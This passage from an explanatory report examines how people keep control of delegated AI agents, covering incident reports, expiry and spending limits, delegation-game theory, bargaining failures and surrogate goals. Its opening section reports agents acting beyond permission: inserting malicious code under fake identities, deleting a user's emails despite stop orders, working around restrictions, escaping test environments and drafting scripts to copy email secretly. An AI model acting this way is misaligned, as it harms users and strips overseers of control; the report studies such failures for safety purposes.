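The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident that same month. According to Eurasia Review, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer rejected the code. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

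This is close to the first test case, but the hour is measured from when the institute noticed the problem, not from when the agents began to misbehave. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were off. The institute found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The rate of about 8% therefore applies to agents under those conditions, not to agents in general.

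In February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar problem in ordinary use. By her account, she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without approval, continued after she messaged it to stop, and stopped only when she ran to the computer it was on. She thought the agent had shortened its record of their conversation because her inbox was so large, and had lost her instruction to wait. The only evidence is her own posts and screenshots.

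Yue could no longer direct the agent. She could still stop it, but too late to save some of her email. A principal who can give orders only through the agent's chat window has no independent way to enforce them.

Anthropic and Meta later said their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. In September, OpenAI described six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that several had occurred in regular use.

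The Hindustan Times describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After a reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised person, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

None of these accounts describes an agent that people found and then could not stop. They also don't show how often agents misbehave, because companies chose which cases to publish and did not say how many comparable sessions went well. Tests with safeguards off probably exaggerate the risk in ordinary use, and cases that nobody noticed are missing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July attack the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified so far.

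The causes are also uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks investigators of such incidents should answer, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that people will keep control of more capable agents.

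### Limits that keep delegation revocable

Revocation is more likely to work if the principal limits the agent's resources, how long it may act, and what authority it can pass on. A spending cap, or access to a copy of the data instead of the original, reduces what the agent can lose or damage before anyone notices. With a cap, however, the principal must either miss good opportunities that exceed it or approve them one at a time.

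An expiry date makes the agent stop unless someone renews its permission. This would solve most of the problem in the third test case, because an agent whose principal had died or lost interest would eventually lose its authority without anyone having to find it. However, each renewal takes time, and a principal who renews without checking on the agent gains little protection.

The best interval depends on the cost of a renewal and the damage it prevents. Suppose that each renewal costs *r*, that the agent goes wrong with a small probability *q* each day, and that it then does damage *d* a day until the next renewal. If renewals are *T* days apart, a fault lasts for *T*/2 days on average. The total cost per day is about

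*r*/*T* + *qdT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*r*/(*qd*). If a renewal costs 50, the daily chance of a fault is 1% and the damage is 400 a day, the principal should renew every 5 days. Renewals and faults then cost about 10 a day each. Renewing once a month would cost about 62 a day in total. The calculation assumes that every renewal reveals the fault, so careless reviews would make the result much worse.

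Limits on authority matter most when an agent can start other agents. If sub-agents can use only permissions that the principal issued, and those permissions expire together, the principal can stop the work without finding every sub-agent. This makes the agent slower at tasks that require outside help, because it can't hire other agents freely. Ferreira also wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down, even when that owner isn't the principal.

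The principal should test these arrangements before relying on them. Eurasia Review recommends that military programmes demonstrate, under stress, that an order to stop reaches every delegated process, and confirm it with records the AI system can't alter. It also recommends that operators practise working without the AI. In the earlier example of dependence, a firm that suspected a fault would lose 50 on average if it let the agent run, but having employees who could take over reduced the cost to 20. Keeping those employees available is worth up to 30 each time the firm suspects a fault, which may not cover their wages if this rarely happens.

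Agents should also be able to give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the problem. An agent that can report a task as impossible without penalty has less reason to go beyond its permissions, but it will sometimes abandon a task it could have finished.

All these limits depend on the agent being unable to remove them. OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environments it had put them in. But something ended many of their runs on 12 July, while the company was still unaware of the attack. An expiry date should likewise stop an agent without anyone first noticing a problem, and it is more likely to work if the agent has no access to the system that enforces it.

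As with reviews, externalities make principals less careful. In the renewal example, a principal who bears only a tenth of the damage would do best to renew every 16 days instead of every 5. The average loss to everyone else would then rise from 9 to about 28 a day.

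## Why obedient agents can still fail their principals

Spending caps, expiry dates and similar limits help a single principal keep control of an agent. But even if these limits all work and every agent does exactly what its principal wants, several principals can still end up with a result they all dislike, because each agent serves one principal while the result depends on all the agents.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this problem separately from failures of control. It models delegation as two games with the same moves. The agents' game values each outcome by the agents' own goals, and the principals' game values it by how good it is for the people the agents act for. The agents choose their moves according to their own game, but how well the principals do depends on the principals' game.

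### Two cars and two routes

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If both take the same route, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. If the passengers are Anna and Ben, the agents' game looks like this, with Anna's car listed first.

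| Cars' payoffs | Ben's car: autobahn | Ben's car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Anna's car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The passengers want something different from their cars, and Anna in particular likes the beachfront.

| Passengers' payoffs | Ben's car: autobahn | Ben's car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car: autobahn** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Anna's car: beachfront** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

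The autobahn is dominant for each car because it scores higher whatever the other car does: 3 is more than 2, and 6 is more than 0. Both cars take it, so Anna gets 2 and Ben gets 3. If Anna's car had taken the beachfront instead, Anna would have got 4 and Ben 6.

Better control would help here. If each car adopted its passenger's payoffs, Anna's car could never do worse by choosing the beachfront, nor Ben's by choosing the autobahn, so they would probably reach 4 and 6. (The reverse arrangement, worth 3 to each passenger, is also an equilibrium.)

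Better cooperation between the cars might not be enough. If they kept their own goals but maximised their combined payoff, they would take different routes. But their combined payoff would be 8 whichever car took the beachfront, so they would have no reason to choose the arrangement that suits the passengers.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control, between an agent and its principal, from problems of cooperation among the agents. Either kind can come from poor alignment (the players' goals) or poor capability (how well they pursue those goals). Anna's car might take the autobahn because it gives speed more weight than she does, or because it has misjudged the traffic.

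Measuring alignment requires a common scale, because doubling a player's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the player's choices. The paper therefore subtracts a central value from each player's payoffs and divides the results by their overall size. In the table, *u*ᵢ stands for agent *i*'s rescaled payoffs, *U*ᵢ for its principal's, and ‖ ‖ for the size of a difference over all outcomes.

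| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual alignment (IA)** | 1 − ½‖*U*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ‖ | 1 if agent and principal have the same preferences, 0 if they have opposite ones |
| **Individual capability (IC)** | (payoff achieved − worst available) / (best available − worst available) | How close an agent comes to its best response, judged by its own goal |
| **Collective alignment (CA)** | 1 − Σ(*m*ᵢ/*m*)‖*g* − *u*ᵢ‖ | How close the agents' goals are to the good of the group; 1 if all have the same preferences |
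| **Collective capability (CC)** | (*W* − *F*) / (*B* − *E*) | How much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents secure |

For collective alignment, *m*ᵢ is the size of agent *i*'s payoffs before rescaling, *m* is the sum of these sizes, and *g* is the sum of all the agents' centred payoffs divided by *m*. Agents with stronger preferences therefore count for more.

For collective capability, *B* is the best average payoff the agents could reach, and *E* is the average in their worst equilibrium. *F* is the worst average they could settle on if each falls short of its best response by as much as its individual capability allows. *W* is the average they are sure to reach. If every agent always finds its best response, *F* equals *E*. In that case, the agents score 0 if they do no better than their worst equilibrium and 1 if they reach the best average.

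In a simplified calculation, Anna's car has an individual alignment of 1/3, Ben's has 5/6, and the two cars have a collective alignment of 1/3. The same formula gives about 0.63 for the passengers, so they are more aligned with each other than their cars are. When both cars take the autobahn, each has an individual capability of 1, but their collective capability is 0.

Sourbut and colleagues want their four measures to be independent, so that a low score points to one kind of fault. Alignment depends only on the payoffs, and capability only on how the agents play. The alignment measure includes disagreements about outcomes that never occur in equilibrium, because which outcomes occur depends partly on the agents' skill. If it ignored those disagreements, an agent's alignment score could change when only its skill had changed. They prove that if any three measures stay fixed, then for any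 value from 0 to 1 there is a game in which the fourth takes that value.

### Perfect control with a terrible result

Perfect control leads to a good result in the road example, but not in every game. According to one of the paper's lemmas, even when all the agents are perfectly aligned and individually capable, a game with two players and two moves each can have only one equilibrium, which is almost as bad as possible for their principals. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, which the next table applies to the coding agents that Anna and Ben use for the volunteer project, with payoffs from 0 to 100.

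| | Ben's agent checks | Ben's agent sends unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's agent checks** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **Anna's agent sends unchecked** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent serves its principal best by sending unchecked code, so both principals get 1 instead of 99, a loss of 98% of the range between the best and worst payoffs. The loss approaches 100% as the 99 approaches 100 and the 1 approaches 0.

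Anna and Ben would do just as badly if they made these choices themselves. The lemma therefore shows only that better control of each agent can't remove the loss, not that delegation causes it. Delegation could still make such situations more common, or harder to escape if the agents act before their principals have time to talk.

Sourbut and colleagues say the agents failed, even though they agree that sending unchecked is the only sensible choice in a true prisoner's dilemma. They argue that agents with better collective capability wouldn't face a true prisoner's dilemma. For example, such agents might be able to make binding commitments, which would change the game.

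Nearly identical goals don't guarantee a good result either. The paper proves this with a version of the traveller's dilemma. In a common form of the game, an airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller to claim between $2 and $100 in whole dollars. It pays each of them the lower claim, plus $2 for the traveller who made it and minus $2 for the other. If both claim the same amount, each receives that amount.

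The travellers' payments never differ by more than $4, so their interests are very similar. But if both plan to claim $100, either can get $101 by claiming $99 instead. The other can then do better by claiming $98, and repeating this reasoning leads both to claim $2, the only equilibrium. In the paper's version, as the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the whole range of payoffs.

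Agents that stopped this reasoning after three steps would each get $97, so less capable agents can sometimes do better, but they can also do much worse. Suppose two agents each choose between two options. The first pays an agent 100 if the other agent also chooses it and 1 otherwise. The second pays 0.99 if the other agent also chooses it and 0 otherwise. If both choose the second, each is within 1% of its best response, since switching alone would raise its payoff only from 0.99 to 1. But each would have received 100 if both had chosen the first.

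### How much the principals can lose

The paper's main theorem limits the principals' loss, meaning the difference between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get. For *n* principals, the loss is at most

(4*K*/*n*) Σ*M*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*E* − *F*) + (1 − CC)(*B* − *E*)] + *R*.

The part before the square brackets comes from agents having different goals from their principals. *M*ᵢ is the size of principal *i*'s payoffs before rescaling, so misalignment matters more if that principal has more at stake. *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures the difference between two sets of payoffs.

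Inside the brackets, *E* − *F* is the loss from agents' individual mistakes, and (1 − CC)(*B* − *E*) is the loss from poor cooperation. These are losses in the agents' payoffs, and *r* converts them to the principals' scale. In the coding example, the agents have the same payoffs as their principals and make no mistakes, so only the cooperation term is left. It equals 98, exactly what each principal loses. If the agents' collective capability were 0.5, the loss would be at most 49.

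The remainder, *R*, covers cases in which the agents weigh the principals' interests differently from the average. Suppose Ben's agent has Ben's preferences, but with every payoff multiplied by ten. It is still perfectly aligned with him because it would make all the same choices. Now suppose the agents must choose between a plan worth 10 to Anna and nothing to Ben, and one worth nothing to Anna and 2 to Ben. The agents' own total is 10 for Anna's plan and 20 for Ben's. If they maximise that total, they choose Ben's plan, and the principals' combined payoff is 2 instead of 10.

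In general, perfectly aligned and capable agents reach a result that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, but it may not have the highest average payoff. *R* can be zero if all the agents have identical preferences or if the ratio of the principal's payoff to the agent's is the same for every principal-agent pair.

Collective alignment also limits the gap between the best average the agents can reach and an ideal in which each gets its favourite outcome. This gap is at most (*Km*/*n*)(1 − CA). For the two cars, the ideal is 6 each and the best possible average is 4, so the gap is 2, which equals the limit given by the formula.

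The main theorem is less useful for the passengers. In the simplified calculation, it limits their average loss to about 3.67 each. They actually lose 2.5, and they would lose only 3.5 in their worst outcome, where both cars take the beachfront, so the theorem rules out no possible outcome in this case.

It also covers only the worst case. Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is "both necessary *and* sufficient" for good outcomes in general, but misaligned agents sometimes serve their principals better than aligned ones. For example, when Anna and Ben competed on price, both earned more by giving their agents a false cost.

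### Random games and limited observations

Sourbut and colleagues tested their results on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, they varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. For each value of the varied measure, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each and calculated the principals' average payoff over the outcomes that fitted the capability scores. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in small games.

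They repeated this with games of about 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, holding the other measures at five levels from 0 to 1. The general pattern remained, but the theorem's limit was further from the actual loss in larger games and when the other measures were low.

These experiments check the mathematics more than they provide evidence about AI agents. No AI system played the games. The researchers calculated which outcomes fitted a given capability score, so the benefit of capability follows partly from how capability was defined. The games' payoffs were also random, while real roads and markets have more structure.

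Measuring real agents would be harder, because an observer sees only some of the outcomes. The researchers used samples from 100 random games with about 10 to 10,000 outcomes, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the agent's and principal's payoffs in whatever outcomes occur. But if two purchasing agents always agree on a price of 70, an observer can't tell whether they could have found a better deal.

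To estimate capability, the researchers had to assume that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Even then, the method gives only an upper limit. Estimating alignment also requires knowing both players' payoffs. Anna may be able to say how much an outcome is worth to her, but she has no list of the language model's payoffs to compare with her own.

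### Principals who act, and principals with several agents

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* assumes that each principal has one agent, that only the agents can act, and that the principals' average payoff is the right standard. It leaves to future work cases where principals also act or are not paired one-to-one with agents.

Principals who can act can take over from their agents, but this may not help. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna would send her code unchecked, just as her agent does. She would gain more from agreeing with Ben on a penalty for unchecked code. The model leaves out the further game that principals play when they can choose an agent's goal for its effect on others.

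If one principal has several agents, the principal can settle their disagreements, but may not know enough to settle them well. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervising agent that divides a task among others and combines their answers. Each sub-agent sees material that the supervisor doesn't, and if the supervisor read all of it, there would be no point in delegating. This difference in information does no harm if the sub-agents share the supervisor's goal and report honestly, but otherwise they can mislead the supervisor. The principal then depends on the alignment of every agent in the chain.

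*MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents that belong to different principals, points out that if Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, no person or agent has the authority to decide for both. It also calls for records that let each principal check afterwards who decided what and why. These would help the principals assign blame, but the agents would still need a way to agree.

### One agent with several principals

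An agent can't be perfectly aligned with two principals who have different preferences. It has to give each principal's preferences some weight, and the principals may disagree about how much.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes Karavaev's result on when principals gain by controlling one agent jointly. Some action must bring each principal an income at least as high as the profit they could make by controlling the agent alone. The principals' total profit from that action must also be at least the sum of those separate profits.

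For example, suppose an agent can write one market report at a cost of 20. A report written for Anna is worth 60 to her and nothing to Ben, and a report written for Ben is worth 60 to him and nothing to Anna. Either could make a profit of 40 by hiring the agent alone. If a general report is worth 55 to each, their total profit is 110 − 20 = 90, which is more than 40 + 40 = 80, so they should share the agent. If it is worth only 45 to each, their total profit is 70, and they compete for the agent. The winner then pays all the agent's costs, plus extra to outbid the other.

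If the agent is an AI, Anna and Ben could usually avoid this contest by each running their own copy. That doesn't work if the agent manages something they have to share, such as a building or a joint budget.

Current software doesn't make it easy for several people to share an agent. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the interfaces it tested put messages from different users into a single user role, labeled with each sender's name. The model has to work out whose instructions take priority.

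An agent with only one principal can also be drawn into serving someone else, such as a vendor it buys supplies from or a company whose bill it negotiates over the phone. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this problem, because most training and testing involves one user whom the agent is supposed to help. An agent trained this way may give the vendor too good a deal, and some tests count helping the other side as a success.

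### Alignment with the operator and with society

Judging outcomes by the principals' average payoff ignores everyone who isn't a principal. When Anna and Ben competed on quantity, giving their agents a false cost reduced their profits but helped their customers. Conversely, two sellers' agents could cooperate perfectly by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, even if that harms others. It is socially aligned if its goals fit those of society and take into account everyone it affects. Social alignment differs from collective alignment, which only compares the players with one another.

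They give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he knows about the harm and carries on, the system has failed at social alignment.

Social alignment requires some idea of what society wants, but people disagree, and voting can't always settle the disagreement. Suppose one person ranks three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so there is no overall favourite. Korinek and Balwit reply that people still agree about many important choices, and that a socially aligned system need only respect those. Such a system needn't avoid all harm to others, either. Most societies let a firm take customers from a competitor as long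 as it obeys the law.

Korinek and Balwit favour rules for AI systems as well as for their operators, because rules for operators are not enough if operators break them or if the systems don't do what their operators want. They think rules for systems may be easier to enforce in some cases. For example, it is easier to check an algorithm for biased lending than to check many individual loan officers.

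### Whether better alignment makes conflict worse

An online essay, *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, argues that agents which faithfully serve their users could be dangerous. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) People's intentions conflict, so their agents' intentions would too. The agents would act too fast for people to resolve these conflicts, and the agents couldn't resolve them on people's behalf because not everyone would accept the result. The conflicts would likely get out of control.

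The original version of the coding game shows how better alignment can do harm. Suppose both agents learned a habit of checking in training, and their principals can't switch it off. Anna and Ben each get 3. If a perfectly obedient agent becomes available, Anna can raise her payoff to 4 by switching to it. Ben then switches too, because doing so raises his payoff from 1 to 2. Each principal now has a better-aligned agent but gets 2 instead of 3.

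But in the route example, better alignment could raise the passengers' average payoff from 2.5 to 5. It would also remove conflicts that no principal wanted, such as those caused by an agent that became hostile in training. Better alignment can make conflict worse, but neither the essay's argument nor these examples show that it usually does.

The argument about speed is also weaker if people can settle conflicts in advance. A large enough fine for unchecked code would make obedient agents check it straight away, without anyone stepping in. An agent that didn't care about its principal's money might ignore the fine. This supports the view, which *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* attributes to Paul Christiano, that aligning an AI with its operator's intentions is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome. "Necessary" may be too strong, since the agents with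 a fixed habit of checking also did well, though only because the habit happened to suit both principals.

Agents could also ask their principals before doing anything drastic. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) examines when asking would fail to prevent a catastrophic decision. It then considers agents that can't cooperate, or don't understand what their principals want from cooperation. For example, an agent might know that Anna wants a good price, but not which threats she would refuse to make to get it.

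The essay also makes the stronger claim that developing obedient agents first could make it harder to align AI with society. The coding game gives this some support, because neither principal would give up an obedient agent unilaterally. But both would still have reason to support a rule that made everyone's agents check their code.

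## Threats and failed bargains between delegated agents

Obedient agents can also turn a disagreement between their principals into a loss for both. When two countries go to war over a territory, they lose lives and money and still end up dividing the territory. Both would have been better off agreeing to the same division without fighting. Lawsuits and strikes can waste money in the same way. Common causes are private information, incompatible commitments and threats that one side has to carry out.

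### Private information

Suppose Anna owns a warehouse worth 40 to her, and her agent negotiates its sale with Ben's agent. The warehouse is worth either 60 or 100 to Ben, with equal probability, and only his agent knows which. Anna's agent can name one final price, and Ben's agent accepts any price up to the true value. If Anna's agent asks for 60, the warehouse always sells and Anna gains 20. If it asks for 100, the warehouse sells only half the time, but Anna gains 60 when it does, so her average gain is 30. Her agent therefore asks for 100, and half the time there is no sale, even though a price of 50 would have benefited both principals.

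Ben's agent can't solve this by saying that the warehouse is worth only 60, because it would say the same if the value were 100. If Ben's agent could prove a value of 60, Anna's agent would sell for just under 60 and would take a lack of proof as a sign that the value was 100, so the warehouse would always sell. Showing the instructions given to Ben's agent isn't enough, because Ben could write a false value into them, just as Anna gave her agent a false cost.

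### Commitments that collide

A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each would like to commit first, because a rival that sees the commitment in time may settle for 40%. But if checking a commitment takes time, both may bind their successors to these incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done.

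A system could promise to lower its demand if it proved incompatible with the other system's demand. But the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so each may prefer to commit to its demand unconditionally.

The game of chicken shows why principals might take this risk. In the table, Anna and Ben each send either a flexible agent or an unyielding one to divide something. The payoffs come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

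| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent is unyielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's agent is flexible** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Anna's agent is unyielding** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Anna gains 2 by sending an unyielding agent if Ben's agent is flexible, but loses 10 if his is also unyielding. She should therefore send an unyielding agent only if she thinks the chance that Ben will do so is less than one in six.

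Suppose Anna and Ben each put this chance at 10%. An unyielding agent then seems to be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 2.8 for a flexible one. Both send unyielding agents, and both get −9. Each made the best choice given their estimate, but both estimates were wrong. If Ben had seen Anna's agent before choosing his own, he would have sent a flexible one and got 1.

### Threats that somebody has to carry out

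Suppose Anna's agent demands that Ben leave a local market and threatens to run a smear campaign if he refuses. Leaving would cost Ben 50 and earn Anna 50, while the campaign would cost Ben 80 and Anna 10. Once Ben has refused, the campaign gains Anna nothing, so the threat works only if her agent is committed to carrying it out or has a reputation to protect.

If Ben's agent gives in with probability *p*, the threat earns Anna 50*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above one in six. An agent that gives in one time in five is not quite firm enough to deter her, because she still gains 2 on average, while Ben loses 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74. He would lose only 50 if his agent always gave in, but that might attract more threats. Ben does best if his agent is known never to give in, provided that Anna's agent learns this before it commits to the threat.

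### What changes without a human

An agent with strict instructions may not back down at the last moment, as people sometimes do. Agents can also make and carry out threats before their principals have heard of the dispute, and armed forces have their own reasons to want fast decisions. Strict instructions and speed both make a conflict harder to stop once it has begun.

Removing human intervention doesn't always make disaster more likely. Suppose Anna and Ben can step in after two unyielding agents reach deadlock, and they agree on an even split nine times in ten. Sending an unyielding agent against another is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 from giving way. Sending an unyielding agent becomes the dominant strategy, so both do it, and one negotiation in ten ends in disaster. If Anna and Ben can't step in, the game has an equilibrium in which each sends an unyielding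 agent one time in six, and disaster happens only one time in 36. But this requires each to judge the other correctly. If both wrongly believe that the other will probably send a flexible agent, both send unyielding ones, and without human intervention disaster is certain.

Verifiable instructions could prevent such mistakes if each side had time to read the other's before they took effect. They could also lead principals to race to publish first, since the one who commits first gets 5 and the other gets 1.

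### Language models in negotiations and crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides found each other's threats credible, conflict tended to speed up.

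That last result suggests that credible commitments alone may not keep agents out of fights. But the models were playing characters in a fictional crisis, and people given the same roles might also have escalated. Newer models have since replaced all three. In an earlier simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), all five models tested also escalated, in rare cases to nuclear strikes.

Commercial negotiation looks less alarming. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then held about 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, but dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. A principal who cares mostly about their own share may therefore still be tempted to send a tough agent, as in the game of chicken.

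### A safe improvement without agreeing on who should win

Anna and Ben could avoid the collision by tossing a coin to decide whose agent gives way, which is worth 3 to each on average. But if each expects to win 5 without the toss, neither will accept it. Even a principal who expects to lose has a reason to claim they expect to win.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way around this disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played the original game, so nobody has to estimate who would have won.

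In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament lets a representative decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's is listed first.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
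| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Refraining with an army is better than either option without one, whatever the other country does. So both representatives will raise armies, and their only remaining choice is whether to demand the desert. If both demand it, they go to war and each country gets −5. The parliaments trust their representatives but can't predict what they will do.

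The parliaments can jointly instruct their representatives not to raise an army and to treat an outcome in which both demand the desert as if it were worth −5. The representatives now face a choice with exactly the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choice, but the consequences for the countries are different.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs with the old instructions | Payoffs with the new instructions |
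|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives the matching one. Otherwise, a country could raise an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that read each other can enforce this condition in equilibrium.

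Disarmament alone would not be safe. If the representatives gave up their armies but used their countries' real payoffs, both would demand the desert and each country would get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have won 2. The order to treat a harmless outcome as a disaster protects the likely winner from this loss.

It is also the harder order to verify. Anyone can see whether a country has an army, but not how its representative values a deadlock. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements based on promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise to disarm. Checking these promises doesn't require looking inside an agent, but a promise to disarm would not be enough in the desert example.

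### Whether the agents would play the same way

The method assumes that agents ignore options that are worse whatever the others do, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in how the options are labeled. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels can matter to people. Two friends who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station, although any other meeting place would be just as good.

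Labels could also affect a language model's choices. A model with evidence that it can't start a real war may demand the desert more often, even if its instructions value conflict at −5. If Aliceland's representative did this when Bobbesia's would otherwise have been the only one to demand the desert, Bobbesia would get 1 instead of 2. The method also assumes that representatives can't make further commitments or delegate again, but many AI agents can start sub-agents.

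In the journal version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the agents have no conflicting interests of their own. They add that one principal can sometimes make a safe improvement alone. In their example, two robots share a resource. One has an incentive to steal it, so the other guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the other no longer needs to guard the resource.

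Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding a safe improvement is NP-complete under their two assumptions, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every large game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea to an outsider who chooses which game others will play. It shows that, for any given list of games, repeatedly applying a few simple rules finds every safe improvement that follows from assumptions like those two.

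### Drawing threats towards something harmless

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Ben's agent gets an extra goal that matters to nobody else, such as preventing Anna from burning her own money. The agent must care about this as much as about a real threat that would cost Anna the same amount to carry out.

In the earlier example, Anna can now threaten to burn 10 instead of spending 10 on the smear campaign. If Ben's agent gives in one time in five, as before, she still gains 2 on average. But when it refuses, Ben loses nothing, so his average loss falls from 74 to 10.

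For this to work, Anna must believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. If she suspects that it would give in to the burning threat only 15% of the time, she would expect to lose 1 by making that threat, so she would threaten the smear campaign instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests compensating threateners for this doubt by making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. If burning 5 had the same effect on the agent as a campaign costing 10, Anna would expect to earn 0.15 × 50 − 0.85 × 5 = 3.25, which is more than she would get from the campaign.

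Anna also has to know about and understand the surrogate goal. If she doesn't, she will make the ordinary threat, which leaves Ben no worse off than before as long as his agent responds to ordinary threats as it always did. He could push her towards the surrogate by making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but if she didn't notice the change, he might suffer more smear campaigns.

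The surrogate goal must not create a new weakness either. Few people can run a damaging smear campaign, but almost anyone can burn money. If Ben's agent took every threat to do so seriously, strangers would gain power over him that they never had. The agent should therefore respond only to people who could credibly have made the ordinary threat. It also shouldn't spend Ben's money to stop strangers from burning theirs when nobody is threatening him.

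### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a third version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

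The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In a three-step method, a model was told to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and then respond to the translation. Each step used a separate conversation, so the last one contained no information that the original threat was harmless. A variant of this method used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

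Fine-tuning was best at making models respond to surrogate threats as they usually respond to ordinary ones. The three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% otherwise.

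The three-step method seems the most promising of the four overall. With GPT-3.5, however, it produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model refused to translate many of the threats. The method may also be easier to show to a rival, because its steps are prompts and ordinary code rather than changes inside a model.

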